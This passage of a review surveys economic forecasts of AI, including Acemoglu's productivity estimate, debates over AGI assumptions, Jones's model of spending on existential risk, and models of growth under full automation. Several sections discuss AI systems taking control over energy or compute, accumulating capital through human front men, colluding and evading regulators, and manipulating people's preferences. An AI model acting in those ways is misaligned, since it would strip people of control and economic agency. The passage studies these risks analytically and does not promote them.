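The share of exposed tasks makes the most difference. Aghion and Bunel's higher figure reflects a different way of measuring exposure rather than an expectation of better AI. It comes from a study of the human abilities each job requires, whereas Eloundou and colleagues looked at tasks. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of three, which is a good reason not to treat any of these estimates as accurate to two decimal places.

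The second row does allow for some progress. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, AI becomes about twelve times cheaper in a decade, and about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating. If costs halve every year, about 80 percent do. Cunningham's complaint is therefore a little unfair to Aghion and Bunel, who assume that AI gets cheaper, though not that it learns new tasks. If AI improved enough to bring a new gain of 0.66 percent every year instead of once a decade, the ten-year total would be 6.8 percent, which by coincidence is the same as theirs.

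The saving per task has a limit, however fast AI becomes. *AI Economics* (2026) replaces the cost saving in the formula with the productivity gain per task, which can grow without limit. But a tenfold speedup saves 90 percent of the labor and a hundredfold speedup saves 99 percent, so further speedups add little direct saving. Any gain beyond that depends on whether people want much more of what has become cheap. The elasticity then matters again, and Hulten's theorem is no longer a good approximation.

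The formula also leaves out new products and AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this the biggest problem, saying that Acemoglu draws conclusions about all of AI's effects on the economy after excluding the most important ones. The reply argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of science came to rely on compute as heavily as deep learning does. Aghion and Bunel also exclude research, and say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason. They also see a practical limit, since an AI system can propose millions of new materials but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory. Acemoglu's exclusion is easier to defend for a ten-year forecast than for a thirty-year one.

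### A comparison of forecasts

The extended version of *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a wider comparison begun in October 2025, lists 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. Their estimates of extra annual growth range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the extremes at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

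Twelve of the forecasts are below 3 points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, and 30 points, from a model by the research group Epoch AI that also ends in full automation. Cunningham attributes the gap to how most academic forecasters work, which is to extrapolate from what AI can already do. They treat those capabilities as a one-time shock that raises the level of output as firms adopt them, after which growth returns to its earlier rate.

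A 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek shows how much this choice matters. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and they do 60 percent of the economy's work by value, productivity rises by 18 percent, a one-time gain much larger than Acemoglu's. The forecast also assumes that AI speeds up innovation, adding one percentage point to annual growth. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI.

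The twelve lower forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Economists at the European Central Bank, the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all adapted Acemoglu's framework, and the last two kept Svanberg's 23 percent figure, which was estimated for computer vision at the prices of the time. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI's effect on productivity would be 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and the forecast by Baily and colleagues, and made no estimate of its own.

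The two high figures are not quite forecasts either. Korinek and Suh assumed full automation to study its consequences. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, says he does not expect growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu has changed his estimate very little. In June 2026, he still expected AI to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and produce a gain of about 0.55 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. He put the corresponding rise in GDP at 1 to 1.5 percent. In his July essay, he wrote that AI could completely replace people in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. Because the forecast now ends in 2036 instead of 2034, it is a new prediction that AI will remain limited, and he made it knowing that models had become much better.

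Little in the current data can test Acemoglu's prediction. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Acemoglu predicted this, but people who expect a boom after a long delay would also expect small effects for now. An effect of 0.07 points a year is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity growth. A sustained rise of a full point in annual productivity growth would be strong evidence against him.

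Acemoglu does not rule out huge gains from automation, but he told Lichtenberg that for those "we really, really need something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near because he thinks current models still fail too often at work that depends on context and judgment. On this point, he and Korinek disagree mostly about the technology. If machines could soon do nearly every task, the 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's formula would be far too low.

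He also thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI. His essay recommends systems that help workers do things they could not do before, such as a tool that shows teachers which pupils are about to struggle. To encourage such systems, he would tax labor and capital at the same rate, subsidize demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and create a market in which experts can sell high-quality data.

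In October 2026, Acemoglu debated the economist Joshua Gans on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints the posts. Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" and calls AI "potentially very important and transformative". He had also signed *We Must Act Now* in July. These positions are compatible with a small estimate of AI's effect on productivity, since AI could do much harm to workers and democracy while adding very little to output.

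## The charge that the agenda is too conventional

Acemoglu's critics say he underestimates what AI will be able to do. Another group, mostly AI safety researchers, thinks that even economic models that assume AGI can be wrong, because they keep features of today's economy that AGI would undo. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, makes this case against both sides of the debate, using as examples Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about a world with far more powerful technology.

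### Assumptions that AGI could undo

Kulveit describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated world onto about ten numbers and a few equations. Choosing what to keep is the hard part, and the mathematics that follows is usually right. But so many models are possible that an economist with different intuitions could have used different mathematics to reach a different conclusion. He therefore looks at assumptions so familiar that most papers never mention them.

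One conventional assumption is that only humans consume. In standard models, firms earn profits for human owners, who spend them. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, some of the economy's output would serve those goals instead. GDP could then rise tenfold while people got little of the increase.

Economic models also take people's wants as given. Kulveit compares people living alongside AGI to a five-year-old living with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new, which is why the law protects children from some kinds of influence. If adults became as easy to influence as children, their purchases would no longer be good evidence of what benefits them.

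A third assumption is that property is secure. A property right is often an entry in a database, and it has value only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. An economist who assumes secure property therefore also makes an assumption about who holds power. Economists also need to count the participants in a market and separate capital from labor in their models. Counting participants becomes difficult if AI systems can copy themselves and merge with other systems, and separating capital from labor becomes difficult if those systems can multiply like machines and learn like workers.

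The essay's most detailed example is comparative advantage, which some economists give as a reason why human labor would keep its value. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because she can't spend an hour in court if she spends it typing. An AI lawyer can start another copy of itself to do the typing. Suppose a copy costs 10 cents an hour to run and writes 1,000 letters in that time, while a person writes 10. Nobody would pay the person more than a tenth of a cent an hour. Explaining the task would cost more than that, so in practice the wage would be zero. The example depends on copies staying cheap, which they might not if computing power ran short.

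Kulveit also illustrates how doubtful assumptions compound. If a conclusion depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 percent. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because the assumptions are related. If people stay in control of AI, then secure property, human consumers and stable preferences may well all survive. In the extreme case where the ten assumptions are either all right or all wrong, the chance is still 60 percent.

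In a comment on the essay, a reader asked which conclusions fail. Forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labor share do not seem to depend on whether AI systems consume things or influence what people want. The reader thought economists could simply add a short disclaimer saying they assume that AI does what people intend and that law and markets survive.

Kulveit disagreed and gave the example of a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests its income. Every system does what the founder intended, but none of the income reaches a living person. If such foundations grew faster than the rest of the economy, people could end up owning almost nothing even though no AI had disobeyed anyone.

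The example is a good answer for papers about distribution, but a weaker one for papers about growth, because a forecast of total output can be right whoever owns the foundation. To claim that people would share in the output, economists need to explain why people would own the capital or be able to tax it.

Kulveit objects when economists present narrow models as forecasts of the whole future, especially in summaries and tweets that drop the caveats. He has no objection to such models when their authors say clearly where they apply. In the same exchange with the reader, he named Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes. Korinek is one of the research agenda's three authors, which weakens the charge against the agenda itself.

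### Whether economics courses are to blame

In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) blames training in economics for mistaken thinking about future AI. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies.

He first criticizes how economists use the words "labor" and "capital". They learn to call anything that is not a human worker capital, so they think of AGI as something like an injection-molding machine, which has an owner and does not start businesses. He argues that AGI would be more like labor in most respects that matter.

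Courses also teach students to expect markets to settle, and Byrnes thinks the market for AGI could not. His *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), published a few months earlier, explains why. When the population grows, the additional workers find new things to do, and in the long run their labor keeps its value. When demand for socks grows, manufacturers build more factories, and the price eventually returns to its old level or falls below it. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. If an hour of its work earned $20 and cost $1 to supply, firms would rush to build more of it. That would normally push earnings down toward cost, but the new AGI would also start companies and find more work for AGI to do. Supply and demand would keep increasing each other, and the economy could more than double every year.

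One economist's instinct is to reject that last step because no economy has ever grown so fast. Byrnes replies that anyone who rejects it must give up one of the other two principles, and he complains that many try to keep all three.

Some readers thought Byrnes had misunderstood equilibrium. A market can balance supply and demand at every moment while the price and quantity keep changing, and economists routinely model growing economies this way. Chips and electricity could also become scarce. Byrnes answered that no shortage would last long, because nature already builds a human-level computer, the brain, from sugar, water and oxygen. His feedback loop is close to the one in the 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which machines build more machines. Economists can therefore model it, though many doubt that it will happen.

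Byrnes also objects to judging change by GDP growth. If a new technology is cheap while regulation keeps everything else expensive, it could transform daily life yet add little to GDP. A reader replied that AGI would have to transform many industries to change the world that much, and that real GDP would then reflect it. In the Epoch AI interview *Economics of AI*, Trammell goes further than Byrnes and says real GDP "is not a quantity". Its growth is an average of the growth in different goods, weighted by their prices, and there is no obvious way to include a good that did not exist the year before.

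Byrnes considers his point about violence the most important. Economics courses show that trade leaves both sides better off than isolation does, but the stronger side may do better still by killing the weaker and taking its property. People who know the history of colonialism, or have only seen films about robots, ask what the AI systems would want and who would have the weapons, but he thinks economics students learn to stop asking these questions.

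Several economists agreed with him. Growiec, an economics professor and co-author of *The Economics of p(doom)*, commented that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool under human control. He prefers to divide the inputs to production into physical action and information processing, whether people or machines do them, though he finds that such unfamiliar setups are hard to publish in journals. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks that this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did.

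Other readers thought economists' training had little to do with it. One wrote that economists doubt superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so, but so do most academics, and that a growing number of economists do study transformative AI. Byrnes conceded that he had overdone the sarcasm and that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes, but he did not accept that the disagreement was about timing. He argued that people already plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, so anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as one of the most important facts about the future. He was criticizing economists who cannot take the possibility seriously because nothing like it has happened in any economy they have studied, not those who think AGI would change everything but is a long way off.

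Neither side has much evidence about the cause. Byrnes relies on his conversations with economists and on what prominent ones have written. Cunningham overlooked the question for two years, but so did plenty of people who never studied economics. To show that economics courses are responsible, somebody would have to ask students about AI before and after they took the courses, or compare economists with similar people in other fields.

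### What Charles Jones would pay for safety

At least one prominent economist has put human extinction into a standard model. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is about the value American agencies use.

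At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP. The calculation counts only people already alive.

It also assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones allows for less effective spending by multiplying three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how many years of consumption a life is worth. Consumption is about $56,000 per person, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. If the risk is 1 percent and falls by 0.01 percent of itself whenever spending rises by 1 percent, the calculation is

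0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

or safety spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP.

The full model adds diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

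Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied between 0 and 2 percent and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline figure seems much too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The reason appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model treats the decade as a single period with income set to 1, so it should value a life at 18 decades of income, but it uses 180, the value in years of income.

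Correcting this has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. Jones himself calculates that if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be best to spend nothing. The corrected baseline is therefore zero, and most of the simulations would probably give zero too. Agrawal and colleagues still report a baseline of around 16 percent in their introduction to the NBER volume.

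A larger risk would restore the case for heavy spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. With a risk of 5 percent and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Heavy spending therefore makes sense for someone who trusts the researchers' estimates but not, on these assumptions, for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and cares only about people alive today.

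The spending paper assumes that companies will develop the technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether people should use it at all if it raised growth to 10 percent a year but carried a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. In the model, they should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the risk starts to outweigh the benefit of growth. The ratio in the United States today is about six.

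How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how much people value being richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, it takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, and people accept a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead has an upper limit, as it does in another common formula, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of about 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should not start in either case.

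Longer lives could change this. Jones finds that people might reasonably accept large risks from AI if it also prevented deaths by curing diseases. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell adds that richer people are usually willing to give up more consumption for safety, but that new goods can reverse this relationship.

### Losing control without dying out

Jones's work is a fairly good answer to the complaint that economists think only about trade. He used ordinary economic tools to study the worst outcome, and published the earlier paper in a mainstream journal, *American Economic Review: Insights*, in 2024. But his models do not explain why AI might kill people. He chooses a probability that it will, and assumes that otherwise people go on consuming with the same preferences as before. His models leave out the possibility that people survive but lose everything, as they could in a world of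 AI-run foundations, so most of Kulveit's criticisms still apply.

*The Economics of p(doom)* comes closer to answering them, because it includes scenarios in which AI takes control. Growiec and his co-author Klaus Prettner explain that a conflict over energy or computing power could lead to this even if the machines were neither hostile nor conscious. People might also give up control voluntarily, for example because companies that let AI make decisions were outcompeting those that did not.

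Secure property might not protect people either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI systems that respect people's property but accumulate capital of their own, either as legal persons or, if the law forbade that, through human front men. Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and theirs grows by 3 percent a year, while the AI systems own 1 percent and theirs grows by 20 percent. After 30 years, each side owns about half.

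In the agenda's own volume, a chapter by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh treats AI agents as independent participants in markets. As Agrawal and colleagues summarize it, such agents could collude on an unprecedented scale and evade rules that regulators designed with human psychology in mind. The volume gives less attention to changes in people's preferences. A chapter by Jens Ludwig and colleagues proposes algorithms that help people act on their true preferences instead of their biases, but this assumes that people have true preferences that the algorithms do not alter.

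Economists cannot easily drop that assumption, because they use preferences to define what a good outcome is. According to the first welfare theorem, under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on this theorem, points out that the theorem takes people's preferences and whose welfare counts as fixed. If an AI system persuades a customer to want what it is selling, her satisfaction with the purchase is no longer much evidence that the market has served her well.

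A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), deals with the second welfare theorem, according to which a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. To redistribute wealth, a government has to know who is entitled to a share. If AI systems might have welfare of their own and can copy themselves, the government would have to decide whether a system with a thousand copies should get a thousand shares, one share or none.

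## Whether full automation would raise growth permanently

Conventional models, which Kulveit and Byrnes criticize economists for relying on, already imply that economies would grow much faster if machines could do all the work. Trammell and Korinek bring these models into one framework in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised heavily in September 2025. They work out what would follow from full automation and under what conditions the faster growth would last, but they do not estimate how likely full automation is.

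### Why labor limits growth today

The framework starts from a production function, which gives an economy's output for any amount of capital and labor:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A and B measure how productive technology makes each unit of capital and of labor. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, so ρ is negative when σ is below 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a study that estimates σ in the United States at between 0.45 and 0.87.

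Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, A is 1, and people supply 100 units of effective labor (BL). With 100 machines, output is 50. If people save 30 percent of output and 5 percent of the machines wear out every year, the economy gains 15 machines and loses 5. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because it has fewer people to work with. At 500 machines, output is 83.3 and the economy gains 25 machines and loses 25, so growth stops. A higher saving rate would only postpone this, since output can never exceed 100.

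Long-run growth therefore has to come from technology that makes labor more productive (a higher B). In rich countries, B has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Capital keeps pace because people save part of a growing output. Capital, effective labor and output then all grow at the same rate and the labor share stays constant, as in the Kaldor facts. Companies have a good reason to keep raising B, because improving the scarce input is usually most profitable.

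### Growth from capital alone

The 2025 version defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. In the simplest case, machines replace people perfectly and the production function becomes

Y = AK + BL.

A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines multiply, the contribution of human labor becomes negligible and output approaches AK. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines changes by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

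g = sA − d

Suppose again that people save 30 percent of output and that 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If each machine produces one third of a unit of output a year, 100 machines produce 33.3 units, of which 10 become new machines. Five machines wear out, which leaves 105, so the economy grows by 5 percent. If each machine instead produces one unit, the economy gains 30 machines, loses 5 and grows by 25 percent. Output doubles about every 14 years in the first case and about every three in the second.

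The thousandth machine adds as much as the first, so growth does not slow down as it did at 500 machines. This does not require perfect substitution. With an elasticity of 2 and A equal to 1, a unit of capital yields at least one unit of output however many machines there are, so growth never falls below 25 percent.

None of this requires better technology. If technology does improve, A rises, causing the Type I explosion from the background section. In the example, growth reaches 55 percent a year when A reaches 2. Companies would also have more reason to raise A, because a shortage of people would no longer limit what machines could produce.

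The formula also shows that full automation does not guarantee fast growth. If a unit of capital yields only one sixth of a unit of output, saving merely replaces the machines that wear out. In the 2023 version of the review, which ignores wear, Trammell and Korinek make this point by comparing the rate at which capital can multiply with the rate at which technology improves labor. The economy grows at the slower of the two rates until capital can replace labor, and at the faster one afterwards.

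People might save less as they got richer. In the standard theory of saving, the growth rate of consumption is the return on capital minus people's rate of impatience, all divided by a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If impatience is 3 percent and that number is 2, a return of 23 percent leads to growth of 10 percent, and a return of 43 percent to growth of 20 percent. A rising return therefore keeps raising growth. Trammell and Korinek find that falling saving could prevent this only if people came to care less and less about further consumption, without limit.

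### What a machine worker would cost

The speed of growth depends mostly on A, which nobody can observe yet. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives a rough estimate of something close to it, the cost of an AI system that does the work of an average American worker. In its model, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year without any technical progress if this cost is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. If the saving rate is 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. The estimated cost is also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

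This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the system costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. The estimate assumes that chips last three years, but the main calculation ignores depreciation. Depreciation of 30 percent a year would double the necessary saving rate to 40 percent. The cost also covers only computing. Adding a $100,000 robot, about the price of an industrial welding robot, would raise the necessary saving rate above 80 percent even without depreciation. However, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and many jobs need no robot.

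Trammell (2026) is much more optimistic about what is physically possible. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, he points out that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and thinks machines could eventually do better, since a whole supply chain could share the work. The comparison is generous because it counts eggs rather than adults, and most hatchlings die young. But it does show that today's factories grow far more slowly than physical limits allow.

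Full automation can eventually happen even if robots stay expensive. In Trammell and Korinek's model, people build robots once a robot earns as much per dollar as other equipment, and rising wages eventually make this happen. If equipment earns a third of income, a robot that can fully replace a worker becomes worth building when it costs twice as much as the capital per worker. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers for the United States, which imply a price of about $850,000. A robot that cost $4 million and never became cheaper would still be worth building in about 80 years if capital per worker grew by 2 percent a year.

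Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably arrive eventually if machines can do all work at some price, however high. For the same reason, they doubt that governments could permanently steer technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them.

### Machines that replicate and machines that improve

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, which allows machines to replicate, would be enough to end the steady growth of the past two centuries. They find that automating research, which allows machines to improve, might not be enough by itself.

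If AI did all the research but factories and hospitals still needed people, better technology would raise output, which would pay for more research machines. Doubling technology would therefore double the research effort. But estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that after technology doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Growth would therefore slow after an initial burst while research machines multiplied. With population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from a third of a percent to half a percent a year. The result could be very different if machines ran into diminishing returns more slowly than human researchers have.

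Automated production avoids this problem because machines can build more of the same machines without new ideas, but they must be able to do so without much human help. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, whose model the 2023 version explains at length, show that if people remain essential for making robots, robots raise output only up to a higher ceiling. For growth to continue, robots working in a robot factory must produce more robot labor than they use up.

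In the reverse case, machines can build machines but making consumer goods still takes people. Suppose the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly 1 and capital's share there is one third. If the number of machines grows by 25 percent a year, consumption grows by about 8 percent a year, and workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly 1.

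Partial automation can still bring a huge gain in output, but only once. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that with an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise a hundredfold if machines did nine tenths of all tasks at almost no cost. A factor of ten would come from having ten times as many workers on each remaining task, and another factor of ten from the automated tasks no longer holding back output. Growth would average 26 percent a year if this took 20 years, but less than 5 percent if it took a century. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come slowly because growth speeds up only after nearly all of the weak links are removed.

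Automated research could still start the process. If machines that can do all production work are possible, faster research would bring them sooner. Automated production would then make the acceleration permanent, which research alone could not do.

### Land, energy and minerals

The most common reason for doubting that growth could stay fast is that machines cannot make more land or minerals. If an essential resource is in fixed supply and nothing replaces it well, output reaches a ceiling, as it did at 500 machines when labor was scarce. The owners of the resource then eventually receive all income.

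Trammell and Korinek think this ceiling is a long way off. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and their share is not rising much. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are common in low concentrations, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy.

Natural resources could still slow growth, so Trammell and Korinek consider an elasticity of substitution of 1 between resources and all other inputs. As in Zeira's model, long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that capital does not earn. Full automation lowers that share from about two thirds to the share that natural resources earn. If resources earn 5 percent of income, technical progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

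This result is very sensitive to the resource share. A 10 percent share gives growth of 10 percent a year, and a 2 percent share gives 50 percent. In all these cases growth is permanently higher, but it no longer keeps accelerating, and it would end if technology stopped improving. Robin Hanson made an early estimate of this kind in 2001. In his model, which includes land, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent once robots are cheap enough to replace workers. But Hanson assumed that the productivity of all capital, including buildings and trucks, doubles every two years, as it does for computer chips.

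The 5 percent share might not last either. According to studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, other inputs substitute poorly for energy in the short run but better over longer periods. The resource share may have stayed low only because new technologies kept making it possible to do more with the same resources. In that case, even a fully automated economy would eventually depend on such technologies for growth, and growth would slow if they became too hard to find. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first.

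Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) are more worried about energy. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, they think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year, which they say would shorten the time until energy runs out from several thousand years to decades. But by their own rule, that time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so growth five times as fast would shorten it only to a fifth.

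Energy use could grow roughly 5,000-fold before it equaled all the sunlight that reaches the ground, which would take about 290 years at 3 percent annual growth, 61 years at 15 percent and 32 years at 30 percent. Solar panels could not cover the whole planet, so the practical limit would come sooner unless output came to need less energy per unit. Growth of 30 percent a year on Earth is therefore probably temporary. But it could last for a generation and make the economy thousands of times larger, so the energy limit is a much better argument against permanent explosive growth than against transformative AI.

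### Wages

The labor share falls to zero in nearly all of Trammell and Korinek's cases of automated production, but wages are much harder to predict. The table gives their long-run results, which assume that technology eventually improves machines instead of labor.

| Automation of production | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people well but imperfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise faster and faster |
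| Machines replace people perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Machines build machines, but consumer goods still need people (elasticity of 1) | Keeps accelerating | Could go either way | Rise faster and faster |
| Imperfect replacement with limited resources | Permanently higher | Falls to zero | Could go either way |
| Perfect replacement with limited resources | Permanently higher | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

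Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once there is enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, existing residents gain overall, though those who compete most directly with the immigrants can lose. The comparison stops holding when land is scarce, because a larger workforce must share it.

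Robots can also lower wages by attracting investment that would otherwise have paid for workers' tools. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation when the supply of minerals is fixed. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) argues that theory alone cannot determine whether wages would fall.

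### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The 2023 version concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth and lower the labor share. The current abstract makes a stronger claim about automated production, whose effects it calls robust, but a weaker one about automated research, which may not transform growth in isolation. The current version also defines transformative AI more narrowly than the earlier one, which based its definition on the Kaldor facts.

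The summary table in the 2025 version has 12 scenarios, down from 25, and no longer includes one in which AI reduces saving so much that the economy shrinks. The 2025 version still cites work on such cases, but adds the argument that under standard assumptions saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating. It also adds the figures on resource shares and energy.

In their 2023 conclusion, Trammell and Korinek wrote that economists overlooked explosive growth because their norm was to study only models with roughly constant growth, not because every plausible model ruled it out. In 2025 they instead urged economists to prepare for explosive growth.

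### Work that only people can do

Even if machines could do all work, people might prefer that humans do some of it. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as work that might remain human. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes a more detailed case. He expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides something is part of its value.

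Imas uses farming as a precedent. It employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, because people wanted other things once food was cheap. He cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin and colleagues, which found that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors and changing prices about a quarter. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

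Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent but of AI-made prints by only 21 percent, apparently because people felt that AI could always make another one.

The experiment is direct evidence that human involvement matters to some buyers, but it does not show how much they would pay for it if everything else were nearly free. The spending figures are weaker evidence, since rich families may hire human tutors mainly because no machine teaches as well. Farming has the same problem as a precedent, because the workers who left it found jobs that machines could not yet do. Under full automation, displaced workers would have to find jobs that customers wanted people to do even though machines could do them.

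Imas claims only that labor would keep a substantial share of the economy, not that growth would stay slow. But a large relational sector would limit growth, because GDP growth is an average of each sector's growth rate, weighted by spending. Suppose machine-made goods grow by 25 percent a year and human services by 1 percent. GDP grows by about 20 percent if people spend a fifth of their money on human services, but by only 3.4 percent if they spend nine tenths.

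New goods can also hold down measured growth, even if machines make them. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, which grows by 5 percent a year, until somebody invents the string quartet. The supply of quartets grows by only 1 percent a year, and people spend a growing share of their money on them because they already have plenty of food. GDP growth falls toward 1 percent, although everyone is better off than they would be without the music. Machines that kept inventing new goods could therefore transform people's lives while measured growth stayed modest.

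Trammell now gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His examples include natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, parts of government and "the human touch". When he also allows for new goods and other reasons for slower growth, his median guess is that growth peaks at about ten times its present rate, or roughly 30 percent a year. He adds that a government could remove the human touch as a bottleneck by banning human labor, which would make measured growth explode but leave people worse off.

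## Whether wages fall on the way to full automation

Trammell and Korinek's results concern the long run, once machines can do all the work. Wages could rise or fall for years before then. The main model of this transition is in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*.

### Tasks ordered by complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing from students' faces that they haven't followed. They rank the tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. This ranking often differs from what people find hard. Walking over uneven ground takes far more computing than adding two numbers, which a computer does in a single operation.

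At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and only people can do the rest. That level, the automation frontier, rises exponentially, as computing power has. Meanwhile people save, and their savings pay for more machines.

The outcome depends largely on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, the automation frontier eventually passes that limit and all tasks are automated. If it doesn't, some tasks always remain for people, though possibly a shrinking share of the total.

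### The race between automation and capital

Suppose output requires equal amounts of every task, and each machine or worker can do one unit of any task it is able to do. An economy has 300 machines and 100 workers, and machines can do 70 percent of tasks. All the workers do the other 30 percent, which is enough for an output of 100 / 0.3 = 333. There are more machines than this output requires, so an extra machine would add nothing. An extra worker would add 3.33, which is the wage.

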